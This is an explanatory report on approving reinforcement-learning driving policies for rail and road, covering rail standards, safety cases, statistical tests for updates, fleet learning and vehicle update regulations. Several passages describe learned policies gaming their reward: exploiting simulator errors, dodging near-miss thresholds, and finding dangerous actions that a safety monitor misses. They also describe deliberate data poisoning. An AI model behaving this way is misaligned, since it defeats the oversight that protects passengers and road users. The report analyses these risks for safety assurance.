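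The required error rates are also far lower than image classifiers normally achieve. Filip, writing in 2022, put a well-trained network's accuracy at up to 97%. If a much better network read 99.9% of stop signals correctly and a train met one an hour, the network would misread one about every 1,000 hours. Even at its least strict, SIL 4 allows only one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Reading the same signal in many successive images would help, unless low sun spoiled all of them.

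Boucault and colleagues set out four requirements for a train that depends on machine learning:

- The developer must demonstrate a level of accuracy for a stated area of use, including speed, light and weather.
- Somebody must monitor whether accuracy falls, for example because a sensor ages or the railway installs a new type of signal.
- Investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did before an accident, which takes a record of its inputs and the exact version that was running.
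- Staff must have the skills and tools to judge its output critically.

The paper leaves open how to meet these requirements, including how many tests would be enough and whether freezing a network before it enters service is necessary and sufficient. It explicitly covers only supervised learning for perception. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would raise further questions about its reward function and the simulator used to train it.

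EPSF would not approve a learned component by itself either. Under European law, it authorises a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, and a change must not lower the overall safety of the railway. Developers therefore need not show that a train would always stop for a person on the track, because a human driver at 160 km/h cannot always do so. An automatic system that detected people as early as a good driver does might maintain current safety, but its failures would have to be no worse than the driver's in fog, at night or on an unfamiliar line.

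Germany's safe.trAIn project, led by Siemens, looked for ways to build a safety case for the neural networks that detect obstacles on driverless regional trains. Its methods may well help other rail developers, but they deal with perception and do not show that a control policy trained by reinforcement learning would be safe.

Some research applies learning to safety-related driving. Seisenberger and colleagues cite work that used a tool called Uppaal Stratego to produce driving strategies for moving-block signalling, in which a train keeps a safe distance from the one ahead instead of waiting for a fixed section of track to clear. The tool first calculates which actions are safe in a mathematical model, then uses learning to choose the best of them. The resulting controllers tend to be large, and nobody has settled how to certify the method that generates them.

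### What the rail standards say about AI

The European rail standard EN 50126 covers the whole life of a railway system and how to demonstrate its reliability and safety. Two related standards are EN 50129, which applies to safety-related electronic systems such as signalling, and EN 50716, which applies to software. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor examines it.

EN 50716 replaced the older software standard, EN 50128, in November 2023. Developers could still apply the old standard until 30 October 2026, according to the German-language edition, *Bahnanwendungen* (2023), from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards.

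Filip reports that the older standard, EN 50128, did not recommend AI as a technique for correcting faults at any SIL. A developer could have argued that this entry did not cover a network for detecting obstacles, because such a network did not correct faults. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the full text of EN 50716, closes this gap with an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in general. The table shows this entry beside some other techniques. Basic Integrity is a category below SIL 1.

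| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Returning to an earlier state after a fault | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Safety bag (an independent check on outputs) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
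| Separately written versions of a program | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof of components | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer who uses such a technique must write down the reasons, and the assessor may accept them. The developer could avoid having to justify the choice by using one of the combinations of techniques that the standard already approves.

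According to the standard, caution is needed because nobody can yet be confident of solving four problems: how to establish that the training data are complete and accurate, how to verify a network whose structure engineers cannot analyse, how to confirm that it has learned the right function, and how to deal with small changes in an image that completely alter the output.

RL makes at least two of these harder. As with cars, the question of completeness now applies to the simulator. Unlike supervised learning, RL also has no labels to check the network's answers against, only a reward that scores outcomes. An energy-saving policy with a high score might have learned to drive well, or to exploit errors in the simulator's track gradients.

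CENELEC is revising this part of the standard but will not relax it. Its draft amendment from April, *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI but "does not introduce new technical requirements". *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the notice of the proposal from the British standards body BSI, explains that this is because standards for checking AI in safety-critical fields are still immature. The notice also says that the amendment should acknowledge AI's potential where safety is not at stake. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Railway Applications* (2026), lists publication for April 2027.

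The effect on RL depends on what the policy does. If a railway's hazard analysis finds that the speed controller has no safety role because ATP provides the protection, the developer may be able to treat it as Basic Integrity software, for which the standard neither recommends nor discourages machine learning. A policy that decides whether an obstacle requires braking does have a safety role, so the standard's objection to machine learning applies in full. Seisenberger and colleagues say that today's rail standards cannot be used to certify every AI-based part of an unattended train on open track, and they point to research on supplementing those standards with UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases.

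Certification is only part of the explanation. De Donato and colleagues report on a 2020 survey of about 60 people from research institutes and rail companies. Researchers ranked safety and trustworthiness as the biggest barrier to AI on railways. People in the industry were more concerned about sharing data and knowledge, and some doubted that present railway systems were digital enough to use AI.

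### A precedent from the 1980s

Supporters of certifying only the monitor around a learned policy can point to a railway example. According to Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, engineers in the 1980s built a SIL 4 signalling system whose optimising function was not fully safety-certified. A certified safety bag checked each of the function's results before the railway acted on it. If this account is right, some developers are now proposing an approach for RL that a railway accepted decades ago.

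The survey cites work by Klein and Theuretzbacher on ELEKTRA, an Austrian interlocking. But *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) gives AI the opposite role. It describes a safety module for ELEKTRA that used AI to do the checking. The prototype had roughly 100 to 200 safety rules, which people wrote in an AI programming language. It learned nothing from data, and an assessor could read every rule.

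Later descriptions also make the precedent seem less close. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA in 1985 with two channels based on design diversity, meaning that engineers built them differently to make a shared mistake unlikely. Thales' product page, *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, likewise describes ELEKTRA as a SIL 4 system with two different software channels. ELEKTRA is good evidence that an independent check can work in signalling, but it does little to show that a railway authority would accept an unexamined learning system monitored by such a check.

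Checking was also unusually easy, because an interlocking deals with a limited number of points, signals and track sections, and dedicated equipment reports the state of each. A rule such as "do not move these points while a train is on them" can be checked without interpreting images. RL could work under the same kind of check if it only chose the order of trains or their speeds, because the interlocking and ATP already have the information needed to reject an unsafe choice. They cannot check a decision that depends on whether a dark shape beside the line is a person.

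A train's monitor can usually fall back on stopping the train, because a train stopped on a protected section of track is safe from other trains, whereas a car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Smoke in a tunnel is an exception. But the fallback works only if the monitor acts early enough. If it detects a person 500 metres ahead of a train travelling at 160 km/h and immediately brakes at 0.7 m/s², the train will still be doing 129 km/h when it reaches them. To prevent that collision, the monitor would need its own reliable view of the track more than a kilometre ahead, and the detector providing that view would probably be another trained network.

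## What would a driving policy that keeps learning have to show before approval?

A driving policy that keeps learning could change after assessors have tested it, whereas assessors of a driverless train can at least expect its obstacle detector to stay the same. Making the case for a frozen policy is already hard. The developer of a policy that keeps learning would need all the same evidence, plus evidence about every later change.

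### A safety case for a frozen policy

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case around a component trained by supervised learning. Imrie and colleagues, at the University of York, adapted it to RL. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, each of which adds an argument and its evidence to the safety case:

1. Engineers work out what the whole system must do to be safe, and which of those requirements depend on the RL component.
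2. They restate those requirements in terms that the RL team can use. An RL policy often controls most of what the system does, so the requirements tend to concern sequences of actions rather than single outputs.
3. They plan the training and testing. A supervised-learning team would assemble datasets here. An RL team writes a training plan and an internal test plan, while a separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers do not see.
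4. The developers design the reward, train one or more policies and use the internal tests to choose the best.
5. The verification team tests the chosen policy, particularly in situations where it might fail.
6. Engineers install the policy in the full system, test it there and record the sequence of events that led to each error.

A failure can send the team back to an earlier stage.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. Its policy received 48 distance readings and set the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle had enough energy for 250 time steps and had to reach a goal in that time without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones.

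| Test | Missions | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | – | At least 60% | No more than 20 steps | No more than 10% |
| Developers' own tests | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Calculation from a simplified model | 5,000 to build the model | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

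The policy passed its developers' tests but missed two of the three targets when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3. This result is a good reason to have a separate verification team, since testing from random starting positions alone would not have exposed the weakness.

However, even the pass was unproven. The 95% confidence interval for the developers' success rate is

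$$0.602 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.602 \times 0.398}{1000}} = 0.602 \pm 0.030,$$

or 57.2% to 63.2%. A policy with a true success rate of 59% would do at least this well almost a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was above 60%, the developers would have needed about 626 successes instead of 602. If the true rate was 60.2%, they would need some 370,000 missions for an 80% chance of proving that it exceeded 60%. That may be affordable in a simulator, but not with real vehicles.

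The lower success rate near the obstacle is also uncertain, with an interval of about 51% to 64%. But the developer has to show that the policy meets the requirement, so an inconclusive result counts against the policy.

The test for unsafe zones has a different problem, because the requirement limits the time spent in them on each mission but the published results give only averages. If three quarters of the missions had 5 steps in the zones and the rest had 49, the average would be 16, well within the limit, even though a quarter of the missions exceeded it.

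The formulas for the simplified model also swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results follow the intended meaning, but the error shows that assessors need to check the written requirements as carefully as the policy.

The example is a demonstration of the process, and Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat it with a physical robot. They also cite a safety case for an RL component on the Quanser QCar, a small experimental car. The component's developers applied three of the original AMLAS stages after they had built it.

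### Approving a version or approving a way of changing

AMLAS-RL produces a case for one trained policy. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes rules for aviation that also cover changes to the policy. The rules have four levels, based on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the policy has. Level D is for failures with minor consequences that a human can handle, and level A is for failures that could kill many people.

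| Level | What the applicant must do when the policy changes |
|---|---|
| D | Declare that the update does not harm existing functions |
| C | Run extensive tests across the expected range of operations |
| B | Apply for a new certificate after retraining; certify an extension separately only if existing behaviour stays the same |
| A | Apply for a new certificate after any change |

A driverless car can kill people, so it would probably belong at level A or B. Weekly retraining would then require 52 certificates a year, and a level A policy would lose its certificate if it adjusted itself during a journey. Ribeiro and colleagues give a technical reason for this strictness. Retraining can alter weights throughout a network, so a policy retrained on roundabouts may also behave differently at traffic lights.

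Another of their rules would be hard for even a frozen driving policy to meet. At levels A and B, a neural network may take an action only in situations where the developer has already tested that action. A car's cameras never record exactly the same image twice, so someone would have to decide which situations were similar enough to count as tested. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their framework as a starting point for work with regulators.

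Bragg and Habli sketched a safety case for a system that changes as it operates. It rests on four claims:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- It can change to another configuration without creating a new danger.
- If it cannot do that, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

For example, a car might keep its old way of merging until a new one had passed every check, and pull over if neither was acceptable. The assessor would approve the procedure for changing the policy and would not need to list every policy that might result. But Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work, and nobody knows how to support the second claim for a driving policy.

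They suggest that the system watch for leading indicators, signs of growing danger that appear before an accident. They also ask whether an RL system should be allowed to update its own safety case (the argument that it is safe) as it learns, which they call "highly contentious". If the policy's model of the road were wrong, the safety case it wrote could be wrong too. But they also warn against very tight limits on learning, since a system that is never allowed to try anything unfamiliar may never find the safest action.

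### Limiting what can change

Unrestricted learning would produce "one of a kind" cars. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe five ways to prevent this by restricting the learning so that a developer can account for every possible result in advance.

| Technique | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bag | A monitor checks every output | A flight control system with one network trained beforehand and one that learns in flight, each with its own monitor |
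| Safe adaptation | The network and its learning algorithm must both meet the safety standard | An aircraft engine controller that adjusts to wear |
| Limited adaptation | The internal settings may move only so far | A guidance system for a launch vehicle, with a bound on changes to its weights |
| Limited actuation | The output cannot exceed a safe force, energy or voltage | A hydraulic machine that learns from repeated movements |
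| Library | The system may only switch between configurations assessed in advance | Control systems with normal and degraded modes |

Some of these examples come from research on dependable machines that were not explicitly safety-critical. The examples also concern aircraft, rockets and machinery, where engineers can use physics to describe most of what the controller has to handle, whereas a driving policy also has to learn about people.

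Limiting the strength of control commands gives less protection in a car than in a hydraulic press. A press is dangerous mainly when it pushes too hard, but a car can hit a cyclist after a gentle turn of the wheel, and braking too little can be as deadly as braking too much.

Limited adaptation works well if the car adjusts very few numbers. If it may vary its following time between two and three seconds to suit its brakes, an assessor can test both ends of the range and several points between them. With 30 adjustable numbers, testing every combination of lowest and highest values would take over a billion tests. Limiting each weight of a large network gives even less assurance, because many small changes together can reverse a decision.

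A library of frozen policies avoids this problem. RL could learn which policy works best on a certain road without creating one the assessor had not examined. The assessor would also have to examine the switches between policies, because changing policy halfway round a bend could be dangerous even if both policies were safe. With ten policies there are 90 possible switches. Learning to choose from a library is probably the easiest form of in-service learning to approve, but the car could never learn a manoeuvre that its developer had left out.

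A safety bag allows the policy the most freedom to keep learning, because the monitor's rules stay valid however the policy changes. But if every override reduces the policy's reward, the policy will learn to avoid overrides. It can do this by driving more safely or by finding dangerous actions that the monitor misses. A developer can search for such actions before releasing a frozen policy, but a policy that keeps learning can find new ones after release.

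### Accepting a change only when the data support it

Another approach is to let the policy propose any change but adopt only those that pass a statistical test. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, showed how to do this with data from the old policy alone. The user chooses the lowest acceptable average return, $\rho_-$, and an acceptable probability of error, $\delta$. The method then has five steps:

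1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Set aside a fifth of the recordings for training and keep the rest for a test.
3. Use the training recordings to find one promising new policy.
4. Use the test recordings to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's average return.
5. Adopt the new policy if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

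Only one candidate should reach the test. If the developer tried two candidates on the same recordings and each had a probability $\delta$ of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passed wrongly could be as high as $2\delta$.

Step 4 estimates how the new policy would perform without letting it drive. It uses importance weights, which also make accelerated testing possible. If $\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability that the old policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, a recording of $T$ steps gets the weight

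$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Suppose the old policy changes lane in 10% of cases and the new one would do so in 20%. For a single decision, each recorded lane change counts double, and each recorded decision not to change lane counts 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

Driving involves many decisions, and their weights multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a ten-second recording with ten actions a second gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00003. A few recordings can then dominate the estimate, and the lower bound becomes so low that hardly any new policy passes.

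The old policy must also vary its actions. If it always brakes at a certain point, its recordings don't show what would happen if it swerved. To get that information, a developer would have to let cars choose some actions at random in public traffic, which is the kind of exploration simulators are meant to avoid.

One of the tests was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The strictest version of the method needed 900 recorded runs to improve the policy, or 400 with an extra step to avoid overfitting. A version using a less certain statistical approximation needed as few as 50. The method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%. The other tests were a small grid puzzle and a system that chose web adverts, so none involved traffic.

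The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the recordings, so a policy tested on summer recordings could pass and then perform badly in snow. The guarantee also applies to only one update at a time. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ updates from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and weekly updates, that bound reaches 100% after 20 weeks. To keep it at 5% over a year, each weekly test would need a $\delta$ of about 0.001, and therefore much more data.

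*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a driving planner. After every 39 simulated drives, the system trains a candidate policy on a third of the recordings and tests it on the rest. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the 90% confidence lower bound on its return is higher than the current policy's estimated return. A rule-based planner takes over whenever it would do better than the learned one.

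The planner learned to avoid a lorry that cut in 15 metres ahead and a car that braked suddenly 10 metres ahead. In congested motorway traffic, its final return was 64% higher than that of a planner trained with ordinary RL. The first planner also improved more steadily during training.

Hu and colleagues call this improvement "monotonic", meaning that each policy is better than the last, but the statistics do not support that claim. After a candidate fails, the planner trains another and tests it partly on the same recordings. Each attempt is another chance for a bad candidate to pass, so the error rate per adopted policy can exceed 10%. The planner also hit the lorry early in training, and steady improvement from a bad start does not show that a policy has become good enough for the road.

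The test measures return, so it depends on the reward. This planner's reward subtracts 20 points for a collision and adds 1.5 points for each time step at the speed limit. A collision therefore cancels the reward from about 13 steps at that speed, not counting any reward lost because the drive ends early. A new policy could pass the test by driving faster, even if it crashed slightly more often. For approval, the developer would need a separate test for crashes.

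Later methods change the policy more cautiously. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the goal as a new policy that, with high probability, performs no worse than the old one beyond a small permitted margin. It describes a method from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) that departs from the old policy only in situations with enough data. If a car has thousands of recordings of dry roundabouts and three of icy ones, it may learn a new approach to the dry ones but must keep its old behaviour on ice.

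Requiring many recordings of a situation before the policy can change its response is sensible, but it prevents learning in rare emergencies, where a driving policy most needs to improve. If the method required 100 recordings of an emergency that happens once in a million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 100 million miles before the policy could respond differently.

### What re-testing would cost

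Suppose a car crashes once every 500,000 miles and its developer wants to know whether an update has made it worse. If $\lambda_0$ is the old crash rate and $\lambda_1$ is the higher rate that the test should detect, the distance needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\lambda_0} + 0.842\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}\right)^2.$$

The constants again allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a 10% rise, $\lambda_0$ is 2 crashes per million miles and $\lambda_1$ is 2.2, so $n$ is about 320 million miles. The table shows how long a fleet of 10,000 cars would take to drive $n$ miles if each car drove 1,000 miles a week.

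| Rise in the crash rate | Miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 320 million | 32 weeks |
| 50% | 14 million | 10 days |
| 100% | 4 million | 3 days |

A 10% rise in the crash rate would therefore take more miles to detect than the 271 million that Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. With weekly updates, the fleet would have received another 31 versions before it finished testing the first. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the old version's crash rate exactly. If the fleet had to measure the rate for both versions, each would need about 650 million miles.

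Small changes matter because they add up. If every weekly update raised the crash rate by 1%, no single comparison would reveal the increase, but after a year the rate would be 68% higher. Each new policy should therefore have to meet a fixed standard and also match its predecessor. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues keep $\rho_-$ at the level of the original policy, which prevents this kind of drift. Hu and colleagues instead compare each candidate with the policy it would replace.

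A developer can get results much faster by counting events more common than crashes, such as near misses or overrides by the monitor. If near misses happen once every 500 miles, the same formula shows that detecting a 10% rise would take 320,000 miles. The fleet would cover that distance in under six hours, so weekly updates would be easy to check.

Near misses may stop predicting crashes when the policy changes. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 ends in a crash before an update. If the update cuts near misses by 20% but one in 700 of those that remain ends in a crash, the crash rate rises by 14%. Near misses are especially likely to become a worse predictor if the policy is rewarded for avoiding them, since it may learn to stay just outside the distance that counts as one. An assessor could reduce this problem by choosing several measures of crash risk, keeping at least one out of the reward,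 and checking them regularly against actual crashes.

### Where the reward would come from

In a simulator, the program that calculates the reward has access to every cyclist's position, but a car on the road would have to calculate its reward from the same imperfect sensor data it uses for driving.

Suppose that passing cyclists closely saves time worth 0.1 points, and that 2% of close passes lead to a near miss with a penalty of 10. The average result is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the policy should learn to leave more room. If the car fails to detect 60% of the near misses, it records an average of 0.1 − 0.08 = +0.02. The policy then learns to pass closely, and its recorded reward rises.

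Human feedback could correct some of these mistakes, but it is ambiguous. A driver may take over because the car was about to hit something, or because they wanted to stop for coffee. Robotaxis have no driver to give feedback, and passengers may not notice a cyclist behind them. People could also mislead the policy deliberately, for example by repeatedly stepping in front of cars until the cars learned to stop for anyone on the pavement. A draft UN catalogue of AI risks in vehicles includes deliberate corruption of training data, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

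A developer could have people review a sample of journeys, or use separate sensors to check the reward. With central retraining, reviewers have time to remove bad recordings before the policy learns from them, which they wouldn't have if the car learned immediately.

### What the rules on updates allow

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to vehicles. According to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, the manufacturer must consider whether an update changes the documents behind the vehicle's approval, affects approved functions or makes earlier test results out of date. For each update, it must record the purpose, the systems affected and whether it sought a new approval. According to Zastrow's (2021) presentation on the regulation, the manufacturer must also confirm that it has adequately verified and validated the update.

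An identification number links the software to the approval. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* says the number should be unique to each software version in each vehicle type, and the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted.

These rules suit frozen releases, which a manufacturer can number, test and record before installing them. If 10,000 cars each learned a different policy every week, they would produce 520,000 versions a year. The manufacturer would have to explain how its existing test results covered all of them. The rule on restoring software would also need to cover updates that install correctly but make the car drive worse.

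The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a provision that seems better suited to learning systems. When a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as a "substantial modification" and do not require a new assessment. A provider could easily specify that the following time may vary between two and three seconds, but it would be hard to specify the changes to a network that may learn any new behaviour that raises its reward.

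However, this provision does not apply directly to cars. The Act exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of its rules, but it requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. One of those requirements covers systems whose outputs can distort the data they later learn from, which would be relevant to a learning car. The provision on changes specified in advance is in a different part of the Act, so the Commission need not include it in vehicle law.

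UN Regulation 185 on automated driving may leave more room for a policy that keeps learning, because it relies less on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A developer could in principle include an argument like Bragg and Habli's in the safety case. But the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. The six-month objection period began no earlier than 28 July, when the UN received the text, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

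In May, the group that drafted the regulation still had system updates on its list of future topics, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles says in a draft reference document that current rules may need review to cover how AI is tested and updated. In November, a presentation to UN officials proposed an "AI Management System" to regulate how companies develop and verify AI (GlobalAutoRegs). These documents are useful for organising a manufacturer's work, but they do not specify how much evidence would be enough for a policy that changes itself.

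### Learning in one car, across a fleet or at a data centre

A single car drives too little to learn much about rare dangers. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles, a car that drives 1,000 miles a week will meet it about once every 190 years, while a fleet of 10,000 such cars will meet it about once a week. Most of the benefit of learning from the road therefore comes from combining many cars' experience.

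In fleet learning, each car uses data from its own journeys to calculate a change to a shared network, then sends that change to a server. The server combines the changes and sends the result back to every car. This can reduce the amount of video that leaves the car, and it keeps all the cars on the same policy. But if the cars install each result immediately, a mistake can reach all 10,000 cars at once.

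Releasing the new policy to 1% of the fleet first would limit the harm, but it would reveal only serious faults. Those 100 cars would drive 100,000 miles in a week and, at one crash per 500,000 miles, would average 0.2 crashes. Even if the update tripled the crash rate, they would have a 55% chance of completing the week without a crash.

If the server instead holds each result back for testing, the method becomes a form of central retraining. The developer can run the new policy through simulations and track tests, discard it if it fails, and combine several weeks of improvements into one release. A 10% rise in crashes would still be hard to detect, but the developer could catch larger faults before anyone rode in the car, and every assessment would apply to a fixed policy.

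In-car learning still has the advantages of responding within hours and adapting to one car's worn brakes or one owner's street. But a few bounded settings or stored preferences can provide much of that adaptation without changing the driving network. The case for letting each car retrain its whole policy is therefore weak, unless conditions change so quickly that a tested release would arrive too late.

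A developer who still wanted approval for such a car would need evidence on at least five points. Techniques exist for all of them, but there is no public example of a road vehicle that applies them together to a policy that learns in service.

| What the developer must show | Available technique | Has anyone shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning cannot move the policy outside a range that assessors have examined | Bounded settings, or a library of approved policies | In research on aerospace and industrial control, but not for a full driving policy |
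| The reward reflects what really happened | Separate sensors, human review, measures kept out of the reward | No public demonstration for a car learning in traffic |
| No update makes the car less safe | High-confidence policy improvement, tests against a fixed standard | In simulation for average return, but not for real crash rates |
| An independent monitor stays the same and still works as the policy changes | Safety bag, with repeated searches for actions it misses | Monitors work around policies in simulation, and Waymo uses one in service, but not around a policy known to learn on the road |
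| Investigators can identify the exact policy that was driving, and the developer can restore an earlier one | Version numbers, update records, saved copies of the weights | Existing rules require this kind of control for manufacturers' updates, but no public example covers a driving policy that changes itself |
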